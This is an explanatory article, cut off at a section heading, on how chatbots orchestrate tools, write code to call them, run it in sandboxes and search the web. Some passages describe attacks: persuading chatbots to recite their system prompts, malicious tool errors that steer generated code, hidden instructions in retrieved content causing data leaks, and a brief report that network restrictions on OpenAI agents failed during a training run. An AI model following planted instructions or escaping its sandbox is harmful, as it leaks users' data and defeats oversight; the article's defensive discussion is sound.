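# Chatbots built from several models: how they call tools, search the web and generate media

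## What an orchestrated chatbot is and how it developed

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. The products that the public uses also include software that searches the web, runs code, opens files and sends work to other models that generate images, video, speech or music. To the user, all of this looks like a single chatbot.

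Researchers call such a product a compound AI system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the deployed product as trained models combined with prompts, retrieval pipelines, tools and guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs). A wrong answer may come from the language model, a web page that the search returned, or the hand-off between two components. These faults look the same from the chat box, so finding the cause requires knowing about the parts.

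### The parts

The *orchestrator* is the language model and surrounding software that decide which tools and models handle each part of a request. The model works from a *context window*, the text and other data it can read at one time, which is measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Before the model responds, the software puts the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and a list of available tools in the window. The answer depends only on what is in the window and what the model learned in training.

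A *tool* is a function outside the language model that the model can request, such as a web search, a calculator or a code interpreter. Each entry in the tool list gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it is for, and the arguments it takes. A search tool might take only a query. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. For a search, the surrounding software reads the call, runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model continues writing with access to them. This loop may repeat many times for one user request. In newer products, the model often writes a small program that makes several calls.

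This is how a model whose training ended months ago can report this morning's news. The model itself never touches the internet.

A *media generator* is a model that produces images, video, speech or music. The orchestrator can call it as a tool, sending an instruction in words and getting back a file.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "find this week's ferry times, make a poster of them and add a short jingle". Products differ in the details, but a typical run goes like this.

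1. The chat application receives the sentence, adds the standing instructions, the tool list, today's date and any earlier messages, and passes the bundle to a language model. In some products a *router*, a component that chooses which language model answers, acts before this.
2. The language model receives the bundle. "This week" needs dates and "ferry" needs a harbour. If neither the conversation nor the user's location supplies a harbour, the right thing to return is a question. Otherwise the model returns a tool call with a query: the harbour's name, "ferry timetable", the dates.
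3. The search tool receives the query and returns links with titles and short extracts. The model reads them and returns a second tool call, to open the ferry company's page.
4. The page-reading tool receives the address and returns the text of the page. The timetable is now in the context window, together with everything else that was on the page: last winter's sailings, a notice that Wednesday's late boat is cancelled, an advertisement for a hotel.
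5. The language model receives this text and returns a clean list of the week's departures. No tool acts here. It is an easy place for a quiet error, because a list copied from the winter column looks just as tidy as the right one.
6. The language model turns the list into an instruction for the image generator, with a size, a style, a title and every time as it should appear. This conversion is called *prompt rewriting*. The image generator receives the instruction, without the ferry company's page, and returns an image file.
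7. The language model writes another instruction, this one for the music generator: twenty seconds, cheerful, accordion, one sung line with the harbour's name. The generator returns an audio file. In the Gemini app the generator would be Google's Lyria 3.5, which arrived there on 4 September 2026 with a choice between short and long tracks, as McNeal (2026), in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*, reported.
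8. The orchestrator receives the two files, or just references to them, and returns a reply. The application displays the text, the poster and a play button.

Information is lost along this chain, as a whole web page becomes a list and the list becomes a few lines of instruction. If the model overlooks the Wednesday cancellation in step 5, the image generator cannot restore it. The generator can also misdraw a digit, and the orchestrator could catch the mistake only by inspecting the finished picture. A more cautious orchestrator would write the poster as a web page, where 18:40 is typed text rather than part of a generated image. Mistakes in the jingle matter less because a wrong note wouldn't leave anyone stranded.

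### One model, several models, or a choice among models

To handle the ferry request, a language model called other models as tools. This is one of three common arrangements. In another, a single model takes in and produces several media itself. In the third, a router sends the whole request to one of several language models.

ChatGPT's voice mode shows the difference between handling speech natively and delegating it to other models. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes the earlier version as a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer to the transcript, and a third read the answer aloud. Replies took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The loss of information was a bigger problem than the delay. The model that wrote the answer received only the transcript, which left out tone of voice, background noise and any sign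 of how many people were talking. GPT-4o took in and produced sound within one network, and OpenAI gave its average response time as 0.32 seconds. The response times are OpenAI's own figures, but the loss of information follows from the design.

Delegation probably persists because it lets a company replace one part without changing the rest. Google launched its video generator Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash in late August 2026 with a limit of 10 seconds per clip. On 5 November it released version 1.2, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026). After such a change, an orchestrator that calls the generator as a tool needs at most a revised tool description.

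A router only chooses which model gets the whole request, usually to save time and money on easy questions. According to 9to5Mac, automatic routing between quick answers and deeper reasoning was the defining feature of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. In ChatGPT today, much of that choice depends on the user's subscription plan and on a slider the user sets for how long the model should think. OpenAI still uses automatic routing, however, and gives administrators of its Enterprise plan controls for it.

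Real products mix all three, sometimes within one feature. The current ChatGPT Voice runs on GPT-Live, a model built for spoken conversation. Since 9 September 2026, GPT-Live has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, two of OpenAI's language models, when it has to search or work through a harder question (OpenAI, 2026). The user still hears one voice. Language models can also delegate to other language models. On 16 October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro, its strongest chat option at the time, several agents that work on different parts of a task in parallel, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

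Google's image models also blur the line between generating an image natively and delegating the job to another model. *Google AI Models Explained* (Gonzales, 2026) describes Nano Banana, which creates and edits images, as a family built on Gemini that uses Gemini's understanding of language, and the older Imagen as a separate text-to-image family. Whether Gemini makes a requested poster itself or delegates the work therefore depends partly on what one counts as "the model". For tracing an error, it is more useful to know exactly what one component passed to the next.

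### From WebGPT to compound systems

Researchers were giving language models outside help before ChatGPT. In December 2021 Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, which described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-only web browser. The model wrote commands for actions such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Software carried out each command and returned the new state of the page as text. The team trained the model first on recordings of people doing the same job and then on human judgements of which of two answers was better. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The ferry request went through the same loop of command, result and next command.

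WebGPT needed people to show it how to browse. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta removed most of that labour in *Toolformer* (2023). Their language model inserted trial calls to a calculator, a calendar, a translation system and two lookup tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text containing those calls. Toolformer learned both when a tool helps and how to call it. However, it could not feed one tool's output into another, so it could not handle requests such as "find the times, then draw them".

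Two systems from March 2023 did that chaining. *Visual ChatGPT*, by Wu, Yin and colleagues at Microsoft, connected ChatGPT to 22 image models. ChatGPT could not process images at the time, so the software gave each image a file name, and ChatGPT used the names to specify which image to edit or describe. Later that month, *HuggingGPT*, by Shen, Song and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Microsoft, extended the scheme to the models on Hugging Face, a public library where anyone can upload a trained model. HuggingGPT handled each request in four stages.

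- Plan. The language model (ChatGPT) received the request and returned a list of tasks in a fixed format. Each task had a type, a number, its arguments and the numbers of the tasks that had to finish before it. One of the paper's examples asks for a picture of a girl reading in the same pose as a boy in a supplied photograph, followed by a spoken description. The plan has to extract the pose before it draws the girl, and caption the new picture before it produces the speech.
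- Select a model. For each task the software filtered the library by task type, ranked the matches by number of downloads and put the descriptions of the top few into the context window. The language model chose one from this shortlist.
- Execute. The software ran the chosen models, in parallel where no task depended on another. Where one did, the plan held a placeholder, which the software replaced with the earlier task's output.
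- Respond. The language model received the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and wrote an answer for the user.

In a human evaluation on 130 requests, with GPT-3.5 as the planner, about 91% of the plans could run and about 78% suited the request. The system resolved the request in about 63% of cases. Success fell from stage to stage, as expected when each stage depends on the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues also named three limits that are still familiar: repeated calls to the language model made the system slow, the context window restricted how many model descriptions could fit, and the model sometimes broke the required format.

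Later products keep this structure with two changes. Their developers set a short list of tools in advance, so the orchestrator rarely has to search a public library for one. The orchestrator also usually plans as it goes, reading each result before it writes the next call, so it can recover when the ferry company's page is down.

These were research prototypes, and the public first encountered the idea in ChatGPT. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let outside companies such as Expedia and Instacart offer their services as tools. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter. Each plugin's developer wrote a description of the service, which the language model used to decide when to call it. OpenAI closed the scheme in spring 2024, though connected apps now do much the same job. In October 2023 OpenAI also added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. Users described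 a picture in conversation and ChatGPT wrote the detailed prompt for DALL-E 3, which made prompt rewriting an everyday event, though users mostly didn't notice it.

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues gave the pattern its current name in February 2024, in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, an essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. They defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrieval systems or external tools. Their main argument was that building a better system around a model can improve results more than spending more on training. In their example, tripling the training budget of a model that solves 30% of a set of programming-contest problems would raise this to 35%, while a system that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. The numbers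 were illustrative, but the example drew on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for such contests.

Such systems depend on many other pieces of software, a drawback that the essay's example leaves out. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could build and run an AI product, and counted 11,508 software packages underneath them. The count includes software for training, so producing a single answer uses far fewer packages. More importantly, they describe dependencies that no software tracks. For example, a prompt may work only because one particular model formats its output in a certain way, and the model's provider can change that model without notice.

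### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in late 2026

All three assistants can search the web and run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to files and networks. They differ more in the components around the language model.

| Assistant | Language model in ordinary chat | Models for other media |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans; GPT-6.2 on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | ChatGPT Images for pictures; GPT-Live-1.1 for spoken conversation |
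| Gemini | Gemini 4 Hydrogen as standard; Gemini 4 Neon for subscribers | Nano Banana for images; Gemini Omni for video; Lyria 3.5 for music |
| Claude | Anthropic's Claude models, in several sizes | No image, video or music generator from Anthropic by the end of 2025; drawings and charts come from code |

Google has the widest set of separate parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists further model families for audio, cinematic video and interactive worlds. The two Gemini 4 names are the least certain entries in the table because they come from a German blog, GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026). Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and a sandbox that creates files that September. With these tools, Claude would answer the ferry request with a poster written as code and no recorded jingle, unless the user had connected an outside generator.

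OpenAI's pages conflict on which model free ChatGPT users get. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna their default in August, and its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed that model at the end of October. However, the release notes for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, and Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* reports the same. The help page was almost certainly out of date, because OpenAI revised GPT-6 Luna for those users on 29 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 23 November to paying users only, with no date for other users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

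The October revision is a small example of the untracked change that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. OpenAI wanted shorter and less flattering answers, and the average length fell by about 12% on its health questions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety document, reported that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. The new version was also the *fallback* for paying Plus and Pro subscribers who had used up their GPT-6 messages. A fallback is the model that takes over when the usual one is blocked, unavailable or over its usage limit.

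## How language models call tools by writing code

In the ferry example, the language model wrote a short piece of structured text specifying a search, and the surrounding software ran the search. In a newer variant of this loop, the model writes a small program that calls the tools. The program can process data that the model never reads, which often saves time and money but also makes the assistant harder to supervise.

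### The ordinary tool-call loop

According to Google's guide *Using Tools with Gemini API*, the model writes its calls to a developer's own tools in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The developer's application runs the function and sends back the result with the call's unique identifier. Google's servers handle these steps for built-in tools such as Google Search, so the developer sends one request and gets back a finished answer.

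Suppose the ferry company offered a timetable tool called `get_sailings`, which takes a harbour and a date and returns that day's departures. A call for one Monday might look like this in JSON:

```json
{"name": "get_sailings", "args": {"harbour": "Oban", "date": "2026-11-30"}}
```

In Python the same call is `get_sailings(harbour="Oban", date="2026-11-30")`, which is hardly an improvement. The difference appears when the user wants the whole week without the cancelled boats. With JSON, the model writes seven calls, receives seven lists and picks out the cancelled sailings by reading. With Python, it can write this:

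```python
week = ["2026-11-30", "2026-12-01", "2026-12-02", "2026-12-03",
        "2026-12-04", "2026-12-05", "2026-12-06"]

for date in week:
    for sailing in get_sailings(harbour="Oban", date=date):
        if not sailing["cancelled"]:
            print(date, sailing["time"])
```

Only the printed lines go back to the model. But the program relies on a guess that the company marks a cancelled boat in a field called `cancelled`. If no such field exists, the program stops with an error. If the field exists but the company announces cancellations in a free-text note, the program prints Wednesday's late boat as if it were running. A model that read the seven lists would probably have found the note.

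In either format, the model has to choose a tool from its description. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when two tools have similar names. The descriptions also use tokens. In Anthropic's example, descriptions of 58 tools from five outside services took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. These services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside software to offer tools to a language model.

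Anthropic's remedy is to start the model with only a search tool in its context window, which it uses to load the three to five tool descriptions it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cut token use by 85%. On the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on calls with complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

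### How a program calls a tool

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools, so intermediate results stay in the program. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, describes how this works for Claude.

1. The developer gives Claude a code execution tool and marks which other tools a program may call. A setting named `allowed_callers` does this for each tool. It can permit direct calls, calls from code, or both, and the default is direct calls only.
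2. Anthropic's software presents the marked tools to Claude as Python functions. Claude writes a program that uses them, with whatever loops, conditions and sums the task needs.
3. The program starts running in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. When it reaches a tool function, it pauses.
4. Anthropic's software sends the call to the developer's application, with the arguments and a label that identifies the program that made it.
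5. The application runs the tool and returns the result. The result goes into the paused program, which continues from where it stopped. It does not enter Claude's context window.
6. When the program ends, Claude receives whatever it printed, along with any error message, and goes on with its answer.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every call, and several calls can wait at once. The time saving comes from the model doing nothing during these pauses.

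A program that calls tools this way can receive only text results, not images. If the application takes longer than about four minutes to respond, the program gets a timeout error. Some tools, including those Claude uses to operate a browser or a computer screen, accept only direct calls. That restriction makes sense when the model has to look at the screen before it chooses the next click.

### A worked example: twenty travel budgets

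Anthropic's post illustrates the method with the task of finding which members of a team exceeded their travel budget last quarter. Claude has three tools: one that lists the team, one that returns a person's expenses, and one that returns the budget for an employee level. The team has 20 people with 50 to 100 expense lines each.

The saving depends on what the program is compared with, so the calculation below compares it with two versions of the ordinary loop. A *pass* is one instance of the model reading its context window and writing something. The calculation makes the following assumptions.

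- Everyone has 100 expense lines, the top of Anthropic's range, which makes 2,000 lines in all.
- The lines take up 200 KB, a figure from the post, so each is about 100 bytes long. At four bytes per token, that is 25 tokens per line and 2,500 per person.
- The team has three employee levels, and therefore three budgets to look up. The post gives no number.
- The count leaves out the tool descriptions, the team list, the budgets and the text of the calls.

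If the model makes one call per pass, it needs 25 passes: one to request the team list, 20 for the expenses, three for the budgets and one for the answer. On each pass, the model rereads everything already in the window. It processes 2,500 tokens of expenses after the first person's result arrives, 5,000 after the second, and so on up to 50,000, which it then reads three more times. In total, it processes 675,000 tokens of expenses.

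Current models can also send independent calls together. In that case the model requests the team list, then all the expenses and budgets at once, then writes the answer. This takes three passes, and the model reads the 50,000 tokens of expenses once.

A model that calls tools through a program needs one pass to write the code and another to read the output and answer. Anthropic estimates that the output, which lists the two or three people over budget, is about 1 KB, or 250 tokens. The program adds roughly another 250 tokens.

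| Method | Model passes | Tokens of expense data or results read, all passes together |
|---|---|---|
| One call per pass | 25 | 675,000 |
| Independent calls sent together | 3 | 50,000 |
| One program | 2 | 250 |

At 50 lines per person, the figures in the first two rows fall by half. The post also gives 50 KB for the same data, which would divide them by four. Providers usually charge less for rereading unchanged text, so the first two rows differ less in cost than in tokens.

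Anthropic says that a program with 20 or more calls avoids 19 or more model passes. This is true only in comparison with a model that makes its calls one at a time, as in the first row. Compared with a model that sends its calls together, the program avoids only one pass, though it still keeps nearly all of the expense data out of the model's context.

The example may also contain an error that the post does not discuss. Anthropic's program adds up every line that the expense tool returns for a person and compares the sum with that person's travel limit. If the expense system also records a laptop purchase, the program counts it as travel. Claude receives only a name, a total and a limit, so it cannot notice the mistake. The program adds 100 amounts more reliably than a language model would by reading them, but it does not check what each amount was for.

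### Anthropic's own measurements

Token savings in Anthropic's tests were much smaller than in the worked example, presumably because real requests contain a lot of text that a program cannot keep out of the context window. In the November 2025 post, Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of retrieving internal knowledge and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark that the post calls GIA. The post does not include the number of tasks or a margin of error, so these accuracy gains may be partly noise.

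Anthropic is more cautious in its current documentation. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, calling tools from code cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%. Each turn in these conversations needs only one or two calls in sequence, so a program saves little, and Claude still has to write it. In ordinary customer traffic, requests that offer 10 to 49 tools typically use 20% to 40% fewer tokens.

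Anthropic sells this feature and all of these figures are its own, though it has little reason to publish the 8% increase unless it is real. The token savings recur across its tests, unlike the accuracy gains. However, Anthropic reports better results when the same method is used to filter web search results, which the next section covers.

### The CodeAct experiment

The idea is older than Anthropic's product. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models use tools better when they write Python than when they write JSON or a fixed text format. They called the Python version CodeAct and compared the three formats on 17 models.

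The first experiment allowed only one tool call per task, which removed the advantage of loops and variables, so any difference came from the model's familiarity with the format. Python gave the best result for 8 of the 17 models. The gap was large for some openly available models, such as Llama-2-13b, which made 38.1% of calls correctly in Python and 8.5% in JSON. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data, which contains a lot of code and very little JSON of this kind. The commercial models did well with JSON, probably because their developers had trained them on it.

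The second experiment tested the advantage of combining calls. The researchers wrote 82 tasks in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning, most of which needed several calls to several tools. A model had up to ten turns and had to give exactly the right answer. Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, completed 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with the text format and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with Python and 7.7 with text.

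The lead of 20.7 points over the text format amounts to 17 of the 82 tasks, a large effect on a small test. But Claude Instant did better with JSON, solving 31.7% of the tasks compared with 20.7% with Python, and most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format. Developers have since trained their models heavily on both code and tool calls, so the comparison needed repeating.

### When code beats structured calls, and when it doesn't

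*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between code and JSON with 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 items from a standard tool-calling benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 models. The largest gains were just under 11 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points with code, and all three failed in the same way. They wrote the characters `\n` in their programs instead of starting a new line, so any program longer than one line crashed.

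Those three failures pull the average for code down to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, but the older GPT-4o had already reached 81.9% with JSON, so part of the gain from code reflects weak JSON results. For the five Claude models, the difference between code and JSON ranged from zero to 6.5 points, and each score had a margin of error of about four points.

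Code had the clearest advantage over JSON in very large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required JSON call in batches of up to 70, but missed some at 72 and failed every item at 100. With code, it completed all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed 100 with JSON, so the limit depends on the model, not the format. Below about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing programs also use tokens.

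The test has a serious limitation, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge. Its tools only repeated their arguments back. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The model's program called the circle tool, ignored the reply and computed the circumference itself. A program can't do this when it needs information that has to be looked up, such as a ferry timetable. The study shows whether models can write correct calls in code, but not whether their programs handle real results correctly.

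Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested that. He built a simulated office with 42 tools for things such as billing, calendars and support tickets. The tools returned data and changed the state of the office, and a task counted as solved only if the office ended in the right state. Rai decided how to analyze the results before running the main test, which used 119 task instances and three openly available models. He also repeated the code condition with tool descriptions that left out only what each tool returns, such as a list of records with certain field names.

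| Model | Solved with JSON calls | Solved with code, return format described | Solved with code, return format missing | Tokens per task, JSON | Tokens per task, code with format described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

With the descriptions, Qwen and Nemotron did better with code than with ordinary calls, while Gemma's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did far worse with code, because a model that writes a program has to know field names, such as `cancelled` in the ferry program, in advance. A model that makes one call at a time sees each result before using it. Anthropic advises developers to document return formats so that models writing code know what to expect.

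Code by itself accounts for only part of the 70% to 90% token savings, because the JSON condition put all 42 tool descriptions in the model's context window, while the code condition had the model search for the ones it needed. In a fairer comparison, Rai had a small model pick out a few tools beforehand for both formats. Code still used 62% fewer tokens for Qwen and Gemma and 72% fewer for Nemotron. The exact size of these effects may not carry over to a commercial assistant, because the 119 instances come from only 21 task templates and Rai wrote the descriptions of return formats by hand.

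The choice of format seems to matter less on programming tasks. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, let a coding agent act only by executing code. According to Patel and colleagues, pass rates changed by less than three points, and Rai adds that costs fell.

The evidence favours having an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude write a program to call its tools when a request needs many similar calls, or when the tools return far more data than the answer needs. This works better with a recent model and with tool descriptions that explain what the tools return. A program doesn't help with a single weather lookup, or with a search in which the model has to read each page before it knows what to look for next.

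### Gemini's "tool_code" blocks

Python-like tool calls also appear in published copies of Gemini's system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. Google has not confirmed these copies. People usually obtain them by persuading a chatbot to recite its instructions, and the chatbot can garble or invent parts of them.

One such copy, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, tells the model to put Python inside blocks labelled "tool_code". It offers two functions. `concise_search` takes a query and prints up to three results by default, and `browse` takes a list of web addresses and prints each page's title and content. The copy also tells the model to search first and then open pages from the results.

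Although this format looks like Python, it works much like an ordinary tool call. According to the copy, a block may contain only direct calls to the listed functions, with arguments written out in full, so a loop over seven days of sailings would break the rules. Variables do not carry over from one block to the next. The search function prints its results and returns nothing that a program could use, so every search result ends up in the context window. The format's main benefit would be the model's familiarity with Python, whose effect Wang and colleagues isolated in their first experiment.

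The example in the copy calls a function named `Google Search`, with a space, which a standard Python interpreter would reject. Either Google's software reads these blocks with its own parser or the copy is faulty.

Google's developer documentation instead describes JSON calls for custom functions and a separate built-in code execution tool for calculation and data analysis. When asked for the square root of Google's latest share price, Gemini runs a search and then a few lines of Python. The documentation covers what Google offers developers, not how the Gemini app works internally, so both descriptions could be accurate. The copy also concerns an older model, and the Gemini 4 models now in the app may use another format.

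### How a sandbox limits the program

A language model may make mistakes when it writes a program, and someone else's text may influence what it writes. Running the program directly on a company's servers would give it access to whatever those servers can reach, so assistants run such programs in a sandbox.

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes the Linux container in which Claude runs code on the company's developer platform. A container is a group of processes that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine and from other customers' containers. The program can use one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space, and it can open files only in its own working directory. When it calls tools, each block of Python has 90 seconds to run, so an endless loop cannot occupy the machine for long.

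The container has no internet access, so a program cannot download extra software or send a file to an outside address. It is limited to the libraries that Anthropic installed, such as pandas for tables and matplotlib for charts. These are the settings for developers, and a consumer app may use different ones. Network restrictions can fail, as those on OpenAI agents did during a training run in September 2026.

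A program in a sandbox without internet access can still use a timetable tool because it pauses at each call. During the pause, the request goes to the developer's application, which contacts the ferry company and sends back only the result. If the ferry company requires a password or an access key, the application can keep it without sharing it with the program, so the program cannot print it by accident or pass it on.

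The tools are the weak point in this design. A tool that sends email lets the program send data out of the container, however strict the container's network settings are. The developer has to consider what the tools could do in combination, especially since instructions hidden in retrieved content can lead a model to leak data (discussed in a later section).

Developers can also run Claude's programs on their own machines, and Anthropic describes two ways to do this. The simpler way is to run the code inside the developer's application without a sandbox, which Anthropic recommends only where running arbitrary code is safe. The other is to run it in a sandbox that the developer builds and maintains, which gives more control but takes considerable work.

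Anthropic's containers expire after 30 days. After about five minutes without activity, the system saves the container's state, and a later request can restore it, so a user can return to a half-finished spreadsheet. Data can therefore stay on Anthropic's servers for up to 30 days, and the company excludes the feature from its zero-retention option for customers who want nothing stored. In the travel-budget example, Anthropic's servers receive the expense lines even though the language model does not.

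### Less data for the model, less detail for the reviewer

Keeping data inside the program saves tokens and is also safer. The model cannot repeat a colleague's hotel bill in its answer, or follow an instruction hidden in an expense description, unless the program prints that text for the model to read.

Writing code makes an assistant harder to supervise. If the assistant asks for approval before each action, the user can read an ordinary call such as "cancel booking 4127" and reject it. A program might instead contain a loop that cancels every booking that meets some condition. The user can't tell which bookings those are, because the program has not fetched the data yet, and most users cannot read Python anyway.

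However, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count inspectability as an advantage of code in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems built around code. A program sets out its whole plan before it runs, while a series of single calls reveals the plan one step at a time. A reviewer who knows Python may well spot a bad condition more easily in a ten-line program than in the last of 40 approval messages. But the reviewer still cannot know in advance which calls the program will make, because that depends on what the tools return.

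How much the reviewer loses depends on the implementation. In Anthropic's version, every call from a program still passes through the developer's application with its actual arguments. The application can therefore ask the user before cancelling booking 4127, or refuse to cancel more than three bookings in one run, though such checks give up some of the program's speed advantage. Calls made from code also cannot use Anthropic's strict mode, which makes a call's arguments match the declared format.

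Timeouts also create a risk that a tool will perform the same action twice. When a tool takes too long, the program receives an error, and Claude typically tries again. Repeating a timetable lookup is harmless, but if a ticket purchase went through just after the timeout, repeating it buys a second ticket. Anthropic therefore recommends calling tools from code for operations that are safe to repeat.

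Calling tools through code also gives hostile data new ways to cause harm. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary MCP calls with generated programs on ten sets of tools, using several GPT models. The programs used fewer tokens and finished sooner, but the researchers identified sixteen classes of attack that this design introduces or makes worse. For example, when a program fails, the software shows the error to the model, which writes a corrected program. A malicious tool can return an error message that steers the correction, and the system then runs the corrected program. The researchers built their attack scenarios by hand, so the experiments show that such attacks can work but don't measure how often they happen.

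They propose running the program in a container, checking the code before it starts and checking the output before the system acts on it. Developers can also use `allowed_callers` to let programs call tools that only read data, such as timetables and expense records, and reserve tools that buy, send or delete for direct calls. Anthropic describes the setting as guidance to Claude about how to call a tool, so an application that relies on this division should also check the label on each incoming call and reject a purchase that comes from a program.

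## How the assistant searches and reads the web

In the ferry example, a search engine chose the pages and the language model wrote its answer from the text the search returned. The user sees only the answer and some links. By then the assistant has chosen what to look up, what to read and what to leave out, and each choice can lose information or introduce an error.

### Deciding whether to search, and for what

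The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question depends on information that is recent, likely to change or missing from its training data. It answers directly when the question is about settled facts or text already in the conversation.

A chatbot can give an outdated answer when a fact has changed since training and nothing in the question hints at the change. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still Britain's prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Either DeepSeek did not search or it relied on an old page, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

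If the model does search, it writes one or more queries. It may reduce a question of several sentences to a few words, and any detail it drops can't affect the results. Claude typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. ChatGPT has run several searches in parallel for complex questions since 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT search with smarter answers and image search*. Extra queries help if the first was badly worded, but not if the model misunderstood the question.

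Chatbots can easily overlook the user's location when they search the web. In ten weeks of daily tests in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Developers can give Claude's search tool the user's approximate location to adjust the results, but the model still has to detect that a rule varies by place.

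### Reading extracts and pages

The search tool returns a list of results. Claude's tool supplies each page's address, title and content, and the date the site was last updated. Google's AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, appears to work from snippets, which are extracts of a sentence or two. Dan Petrovic of the search-marketing firm DEJAN got AI Mode to print what looked like its search results, and DEJAN's *AI Mode Internals* reproduces them. Each record has a query, a snippet, a title and an address, and some have a publication date. The printout is weak evidence because it contained garbled dates and addresses, and AI Mode's output also described a Wikipedia tool that Petrovic concluded was made up.

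A search snippet leaves out the surrounding text, so it omits any exception in the next sentence. It can also match the query but be out of date. When Full Fact asked chatbots how much money asylum seekers receive, several gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude presented the old figure as current in some of their answers. The date of a site's last update doesn't help much, because a page updated yesterday can contain a figure from two years ago.

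The model can open a page to recover the missing context, unless the page is offline or behind a paywall. But longer text costs more. On Anthropic's developer platform, search results count as input tokens when they arrive and again on every later turn, which gives developers a reason to limit how much the model reads.

Once the page is open, the model has to find the right passage. In the ferry example, it could copy last winter's sailings instead of this week's. Its choice can also vary from day to day. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European title, and on other days that it was 2022.

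A search that finds nothing can also mislead. Claude's tool then returns an empty list, which shows only that this query had no matches. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a case in which a Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and therefore answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

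### Writing the answer and attaching the links

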